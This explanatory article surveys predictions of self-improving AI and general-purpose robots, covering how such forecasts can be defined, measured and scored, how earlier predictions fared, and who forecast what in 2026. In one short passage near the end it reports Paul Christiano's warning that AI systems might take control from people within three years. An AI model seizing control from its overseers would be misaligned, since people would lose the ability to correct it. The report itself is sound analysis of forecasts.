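# Predictions of self-improving AI and capable robots: who made them, on what grounds, and how they have turned out

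## What is being predicted, and how can such a prediction be checked?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Some forecasters and AI developers expect AI to take over the work of building AI within a few years. The idea of machines that design machines goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine "could design even better machines". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses this passage alongside today's claims. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now means accelerating capability gains from recursive self-improvement. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, an arm or a humanoid robot. Some engineers and companies expect robots to do general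 physical work within a few years too.

People who argue about these predictions often have different events in mind. A dispute in November 2026 began with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, which develops Claude, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, discussed the same findings in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* and saw almost no evidence that AI was building its successors on its own.

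### Three senses of self-improvement

In the mildest sense of self-improvement, AI helps human researchers build better AI. Ball calls this weak recursion and compares it to Iron Age smiths using iron to make more iron. By that standard, self-improvement began years ago. It can also be fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR their research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR still attributed most of the doubling in the pace of research to AI.

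A stronger claim is that AI systems do most of the research while people choose the goals and check the results. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how much research its agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps, can complete without human intervention. In October 2026 they completed 46% of research assignments of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share was 35%. The estimates come with a warning that agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and that work which looks finished can need substantial correction.

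Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires an AI to plan and build its successor without human researchers. Ball holds that no technology has ever done this. He also suspects that human researchers very often wrote the "well-specified tasks" in METR's finding, under goals that human managers set. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserved the term for fully autonomous successor-building, while other writers apply it to any use of AI in AI research. A prediction of "recursive self-improvement by 2027" that didn't specify a sense had therefore already come true in the mild sense while people were still arguing over the strong one.

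### Milestones for AI research

Forecasters get round part of this ambiguity with narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) arranges them in a sequence:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI system that can do all the coding work of an AI company without human programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI system that can fully automate AI research and development, with research taste that matches the top human researcher's, so that human researchers become obsolete |
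| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A superhuman AI researcher differs from an automated coder in its research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. An automated coder lets a company set up experiments faster, but people still have to decide which ones to run with limited computing power. Once AI systems make those choices as well as the best people do, the company no longer needs human researchers, and self-improvement in the strong sense becomes possible. The standard for top-expert-dominating AI covers law, medicine, management and the rest of intellectual work as well as AI research. The group defines superintelligence, the level above that, as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

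The spacing between milestones is much less certain than their order. In some of the group's simulations, superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power arrives. Definitions also change between publications. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind the group's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, required a "superhuman coder" to work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. An automated coder need not be that fast, so predicted dates for the two are not exactly comparable.

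### Robots: demonstration, product, general competence

The definition of top-expert-dominating AI covers only cognitive tasks. A system could meet it and still be unable to empty a dishwasher, so predictions about robots need separate milestones.

In a staged demonstration, a company films a robot performing a task under conditions the company chose. The film proves that the hardware can make the movements. It does not show how many takes failed, whether the objects stood in rehearsed positions, or whether a person steered the robot from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. Teleoperation is an ordinary way to collect training data, but a viewer who does not know about it will credit the robot with the operator's skill.

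A working product does a defined job for a paying customer, day after day, in a setting the customer may have rearranged to suit it. An outsider can ask how many robots are in paid use, how many hours they run between human interventions, and how the cost per task compares with a worker's wage. Many demonstrated robots never become products, perhaps partly because errors add up over a long task. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot completes each with 95% reliability but can't recover from an error, it finishes the whole chore only about 36% of the time. That is often enough to film a successful demonstration, but too unreliable for a product customers would buy.

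A prediction of general physical competence is a much larger claim. The robot would have to do a wide range of tasks in unfamiliar homes and workplaces, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for, about as reliably as a person. Success in one warehouse confirms a prediction about a product but does not settle whether robots will reach general competence.

### Two measures of progress

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates each model's success rate to task length. With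 t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and k for the steepness of the curve, such a curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

At t = h the success rate is one half. The horizon h measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the METR tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

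The margins of error are wide, and a horizon measured on one kind of work does not carry over to another. METR (2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors, cited a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The original tasks were also unusually tidy for office work. The paper rated their "messiness" on a 16-point scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

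METR has since tried to close that gap by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of research taste, which the later milestones depend on.

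A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into one score. A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. An index uses all the results together to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so models from different years can be placed on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version (AECI). The units mean little, so analysts mostly look at how fast the scores rise. METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This does not mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable or the staff 1.9 times as productive. According to Infobae,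 METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

### Medians, likely years and conditions

An uncertain forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode, or most likely year, is the year given the highest probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and divides the other 50% between later decades and the possibility that it never happens. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

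AI forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates, because an event can come only a few years sooner than expected but many decades later. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, in a publication by the group.

Readers can easily mistake the year in a scenario for a median forecast, as the response to *AI 2027* shows. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which AI research takes off in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work) and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the authors, had explained from the start that Kokotajlo's median had moved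 to 2028. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) nevertheless called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment". The title invited that reading, but an uneventful 2027 would not by itself contradict their forecast.

A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumption holds. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", according to a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. AI companies could well slow down deliberately, since Anthropic's chief executive had called for a voluntary slowdown and several rival companies had backed him, as The Indian Express reported. Someone would then have to decide whether the slowdown was "substantial". If it was, the forecast would count as neither a hit nor a miss, so a forecaster who decides this after the date has passed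 can excuse almost any miss.

A prediction can be checked if it has a resolution criterion, meaning an observable fact, fixed in advance, that decides whether it came true. The milestones for AI research do not quite meet this standard. The AI Futures Project (2026), in its August update, described an automated coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, but no company ever has to make that choice. Another difficulty, which Ball pointed out early in 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, is that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one discrete event, and most of it will take place out of public view. METR's work at Anthropic supports the point about public view. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that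 METR had found most informative.

A usable criterion would name a company, a document and a date. One example would be that a particular AI company reports in its annual filing, by the end of 2028, that it employs nobody to write or review code. A criterion this precise matches the milestone less closely, because a company might reach the milestone and still keep its programmers. Robots are easier to test in public. A criterion could require that a robot clear a table and load the dishwasher in nine out of ten homes it has never entered, without a remote operator, while an independent observer keeps count.

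### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has resolved, the Brier score measures how far the stated probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A probability forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always answers 50%.

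The rule also rewards candour. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster announces p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the last term disappears only when p equals q. A forecaster who rightly believes 60% can expect 0.24, and one who believes 60% but announces 90% to attract attention can expect 0.33. The AI Futures Project has put its current view in a form that the rule can handle, with a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. At the 65% end the score will be about 0.12 if it arrives in time and 0.42 if it does not, and at the 35% end the reverse, provided that the parties can agree on whether it has arrived.

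A single miss cannot refute a forecast stated as a probability, because someone who gives events a 60% chance expects four in ten of them not to happen. The miss is still modest evidence against the forecaster. If a sceptic had given the same event a 10% chance, then the sceptic assigned 90% to what happened and the forecaster 40%, so an onlooker should shift the odds between their two views by a factor of 2.25 towards the sceptic. Ten misses in a row on unrelated questions at 60% would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about one in 10,000 if the forecaster's probabilities were right. But forecasts about AI are seldom unrelated. Ten predictions that all depend on the same technical advance can fail together, so their misses should count more like one miss than like ten separate ones.

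The stronger kind of evidence accumulates when a predicted date slips by a year every year. If a forecaster announces each January that an event is as likely as not within twelve months, then after five years without the event the forecaster has given a probability of one in 32 to what happened. The forecaster has also scored 0.25 each year, while a sceptic who said 10% each year has scored 0.01. More distant dates take longer to test. A median that always stays five years away implies a chance of roughly 13% each year. On that forecast, the probability of ten years without the event is 25%, and of twenty years about 6%.

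Forecasters can reasonably move a date later to some extent, since each year without the event rules out the earliest dates in the range. But new evidence should sometimes move a date earlier. The AI Futures Project moved its dates for automated coding later in December 2025 and then earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so its dates have not slipped steadily, though each of those forecasts must still be checked when its date arrives.

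## How did the predictions of earlier decades turn out?

Forecasters have been setting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the early dates have passed. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, set some of the earliest dates in a 1957 lecture he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics would value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount.

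Only the chess prediction has a clear test, and it came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997. Whether the other three came true depends on what counts as an important theorem, valuable music or a computational theory. A writer at Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, was struck by how much change such well-informed people had expected in about ten years. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

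Simon's most quoted sentence is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but he wrote it for a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, traced it to that essay. His *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) points out that Simon expected machines to take only the work in which their advantage over people was largest, and people to keep the rest, including manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions held up remarkably well. Simon's prediction about employment was therefore narrower than the quotation suggests, but his technical claim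 was still wrong, because no machine in 1980 could do all the work that a person could.

Writers also often quote Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The quotation comes from a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust it. Minsky denied it when the article came out and later said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the article contained imaginary quotations and described scenes Darrach never saw. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. A more reliable source is Minsky's own 1967 writing, which predicted that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". That prediction was also wrong,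 if a generation is about thirty years.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper about the brain, language and memory, Good (1965) argued for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better successor.

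One objection at the time was that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence for that figure. He also assumed that improvements would not become much harder to find as the machines got better. Present-day forecasters try to test that assumption with data.

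Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, to learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and to be good at language. This describes today's leading AI systems fairly well, apart from his suggestion that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. He was much less successful with dates, which he gave on at least four occasions, according to Muehlhauser:

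| Year of statement | Good's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1959 | About 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989, if it happened within a century at all |
| 1962 | 1978 |
| 1965 | More probable than not by the end of the twentieth century |
| 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central estimate moved fifteen years later, so the predicted event was further away in 1970 than it had been in 1959. The 1965 prediction was the most cautious of the four. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, its Brier score is about 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

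### Forecasts from computer hardware

By the 1990s forecasters had several decades of measurements of computer hardware to work from. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied largely on the trend in hardware to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which such intelligence would make the future unpredictable. He knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such intelligence within thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

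The thirty years ended in 2023 without an AI that clearly surpassed human intelligence in general. The wider range has about four years left, and the AI Futures Project's current forecasts fall inside it. Vinge's prediction is hard to judge, though, because he allowed for several routes besides AI, including biological enhancement and people working very closely with computers. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose reading, one could argue that the event happened years ago.

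The hardware trend was also a less reliable basis for prediction than its smoothness suggested, because nobody knew how much computing power the brain used. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching it. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computation than most people believed, in which case the shortfall could be a factor of ten billion. Vinge expected the software to take longer still, since writing it would involve many false starts. He said that if his prediction failed, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. Total computing power kept growing well after that.

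The estimate of ten to forty years came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who also explained why robots might lag behind other AI. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained extremely hard to reproduce, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution: animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain does this work without conscious effort, so people underestimate its difficulty. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people find it hard, but how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

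Others had come close to the idea before him. Good argued in 1962 that a human baby's ancestors had been evolving for billions of years but had been human for only about a million. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that going from there to a baby Newton would mostly be a matter of money. In a 1960 essay quoted by Langlois, Simon wrote that people would continue to do some things better than machines, including using their hands and senses flexibly, and their legs on rough ground.

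Moravec still expected robots to catch up, and in *Robot* (1999) he predicted general-purpose machines with roughly the mental capacity of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. The first two dates passed without general-purpose robots on the market. Moravec's paradox has held up better than his schedule. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, by the research group AI Impacts, compared AI researchers' forecasts for specific milestones with what had happened since. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics more slowly. Game playing had also advanced more slowly than expected, which the paradox does not explain. Makers of driverless cars also found perception difficult on public roads.

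Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, also extrapolated from hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the singularity at 2045. Neither year has arrived, but people have scored the 1999 book's many predictions for 2009 and 2019.

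Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 himself and called 86% of them correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade them independently on a five-point scale from true to false, and only about four in ten of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". When he repeated the exercise for 2019, the share fell to about a quarter, and more than half of the ratings were plain "false". Part of the gap for 2009 arose because some predictions were worded loosely enough for a generous grader to count them as correct, and authors grading their own work are tempted to be generous. The lower marks for 2019 are less surprising, since those predictions looked twenty years ahead rather than ten. But "false" covers both predictions that came true a few years late and those that were wrong altogether. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong,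 Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of five case studies for a method of judging predictions about AI.

### Studies of larger collections

A few famous predictions may not be typical of their time, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned two researchers to collect predictions from many authors. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of these that gave a date for the creation of AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

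Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the dates that experts and non-experts gave, but could not show that the two groups were equally accurate. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence against their predictions, because if their dates are far apart, most of them must be wrong whatever happens. Expertise might not help because a weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody has ever had that kind of feedback on predictions of human-level AI.

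AI Impacts (2015) later reanalysed the same predictions, partly because it was unclear how to turn a remark into a date. Armstrong and Sotala had treated each prediction as a median. AI Impacts instead recorded the latest year in which the speaker still thought AI unlikely and the earliest year in which the speaker thought it likely. For example, someone who said human-level AI would not exist in 2050 might have doubted 2065 as well, so 2050 was only a lower limit on that person's date. The group acknowledged that either method could mislead.

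AI Impacts' summary, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, mostly concerns who predicts that AI will arrive early. The six predictions from before 1980 probably gave systematically shorter waits than later ones. Researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence were more optimistic than other AI researchers, and people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. AI Impacts found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. If they did, older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation.

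In a 1972 survey, the typical researcher was much less optimistic than Simon and Minsky had been in public. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was still too early.

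### Do the old failures count against present forecasts?

Sceptics often argue that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in about twenty years, and that the latest promises are no more credible than the earlier ones. The method in the section on scoring can be used to estimate how strong this evidence is. If a forecaster had said every year since 1960 that the median arrival date was twenty years away, that would imply about a 3.4% chance of arrival each year, and about a 10% chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI. Someone who thought human-level AI impossible before 2026 would have given that outcome a probability of 100%, about ten times as high. This is substantial evidence against the perpetual twenty-year forecast. How much it counts against present forecasters depends on whether they are reasoning in the same way.

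The failures were also less regular than the argument assumes. After reading several histories of AI and looking up the original sources of many predictions, Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow problems. Some of them worked, including one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The misses in one collection of forecasts are also far from independent, because Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from only three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews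 in 2011 and 2012.

Selective memory also makes the record look worse. People repeat Simon's line about twenty years but seldom mention the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that partnership between people and computers would come before machines could think for themselves. He thought this period might last 15 years, but allowed that it could be 10 or 500. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take five to 500 years. Ranges this wide are seldom wrong, but they are of little use for planning. Many other old forecasts cannot be scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often too imprecise.

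Selective memory is only part of the explanation. Simon, Minsky and Good were among the best-informed people of their time, and all three expected machines to advance much sooner than they did. Part of the reason was that many early researchers thought a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, and that they could then apply the same principles elsewhere. Deep Blue undermined that belief in 1997, when it beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else.

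Present-day forecasters have better measurements than Simon or Good did. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil could measure how fast computers were improving, but they had to guess what a given amount of computing power would make possible. Time horizons and capabilities indexes remove much of that guesswork by measuring what AI systems do. Forecasters must still assume that success on the measured tasks will carry over to other tasks, as the early researchers assumed about chess. That assumption is more plausible now than in 1960 because the tasks in today's tests are much more varied than chess and include many real software tasks. It is weakest for research taste, which the tests hardly cover, and for physical work, where the forecasters who followed Moravec set their dates too early even though they had a specific reason to expect delay.

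## Who expects self-improving AI within a few years, and who does not?

By late 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI and several independent forecasters were talking about AI taking over AI research by about 2028. Panels of forecasters gave later dates, and some well-known researchers doubted that present methods would get that far. These groups disagree partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, and partly because they are predicting different events.

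### Company leaders

In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that there was about a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant that a leading model could train its own successor autonomously. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a smaller, cheaper model might do it within a year or two.

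Clark relied mainly on public evidence that AI could already do much of the engineering in AI development. He thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but might not need to, since the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it. Still, doubts about AI's creativity kept him from choosing 2027. He wrote that if his forecast failed and no model could train its successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably had a fundamental deficiency that people would have to fix.

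In October Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the year he had previously favored. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reported that he now expected it a year earlier. The change may have been smaller than that, because his May figures left about 30% for 2027 and at least 30% for 2028, so a small shift could have put 2027 ahead. Clark did not give a new percentage.

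His new evidence was recent results in mathematics and TasteVal, a test of research taste from the group P-Zero Research. Each of 20 models proposed experiments for eight problems in AI development, a coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of human experts with less than half the computing power for experiments. By this measure, the best models had doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the quality of the final result, the doubling time was still 14.6 months.

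TasteVal is good evidence of how well a model can design experiments. It is much weaker evidence that a model could run a research programme, because it does not test whether the model can decide which problems are worth studying. In June, Anthropic had written that it was "not yet clear" whether Claude could do this, in a passage that Mint's *AI needs brake pedal* reproduced.

Clark went further in a later issue of the newsletter, *Import AI 480*, writing that the world was in the early stages of the singularity. He defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Under this definition, which is looser than Vinge's, the singularity can have begun even though no AI can yet build its successor.

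OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that collects recent statements by AI companies. In September the company said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern. A target gives staff something to work towards, so it need not be the date that managers think most likely.

Accounts of Anthropic's position differ. *Monday AI Radar 23*, a newsletter issue on the forum LessWrong, reported that the company was on track to automate AI research fully as soon as early 2027. The summary by therandomarchivist reported only that Anthropic considered it plausible that AI could by then "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. That statement would hold if AI dramatically accelerated the work while people still directed every project. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist,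 had earlier suggested that AI might begin to train its own successors between 2027 and 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, usually talks about a different milestone, a "country of geniuses in a data center". According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026), in February he gave it a 90% chance within ten years and expected it much sooner, perhaps within a year or a few years. In September he wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This claim about the present is plausible only in the milder senses of "recursive self-improvement".

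Two remarks from Google in October also concern self-improvement in the mild sense. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement) and that its researchers and models were creating the next models together. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months. In these remarks, neither man said when people would become unnecessary, though therandomarchivist treats them as signs that autonomous AI research is close.

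### Forecasters outside the companies' management

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, and previously led safety work at the US government's AI institute. In November he told Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow down. In lectures the same month, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned of a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years. He acknowledged that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could provide a probability, so any number was a subjective opinion.

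Christiano used to expect much slower progress. Patel's earlier interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2023), gave his figures as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The milestones in the two interviews were not identical, so these numbers show the direction of his change better than its size. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, from the newsletter thezvi (2026), quotes him as admitting that AI had "moved way faster than I anticipated". As recent reasons for changing his mind, he cited AI systems' strong performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic. METR's caution about tasks that are easy to verify applies to much of this evidence.

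Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, thinks METR's report should not have surprised anyone who had listened to Anthropic and OpenAI. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects that by 2030 AI systems will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). He was less optimistic in the past, and recalled in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models were less productive because they lacked basic abilities to learn.

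*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, in line with his group's November forecast. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems would find ever better ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips, and might achieve ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

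Erdil's forecast is still early by the standards of most public debate. The two men agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that even the lower one was high enough for governments to need a plan.

### Later dates and doubts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

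These medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before then that AGI existed. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until some years later. The panel's overall view is therefore later than the headline date suggests. The panel answered months before TasteVal and METR's report on Anthropic, so its figures do not reveal whether the experts would find that evidence persuasive.

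On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the community forecast on 26 July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question has a fixed list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second adds harder tests, such as having a robot assemble a model car. An AI could therefore automate AI research completely and still fail the second set of tests because robots were not yet capable enough.

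Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in September that large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His prediction has no date, so a year of slow progress would not confirm it, but it would be wrong if an AI built mainly from a language model met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

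Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Someone could agree with him about that model and still expect AGI in 2028. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, estimated in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said this before most of the progress that changed Clark's and Christiano's minds.

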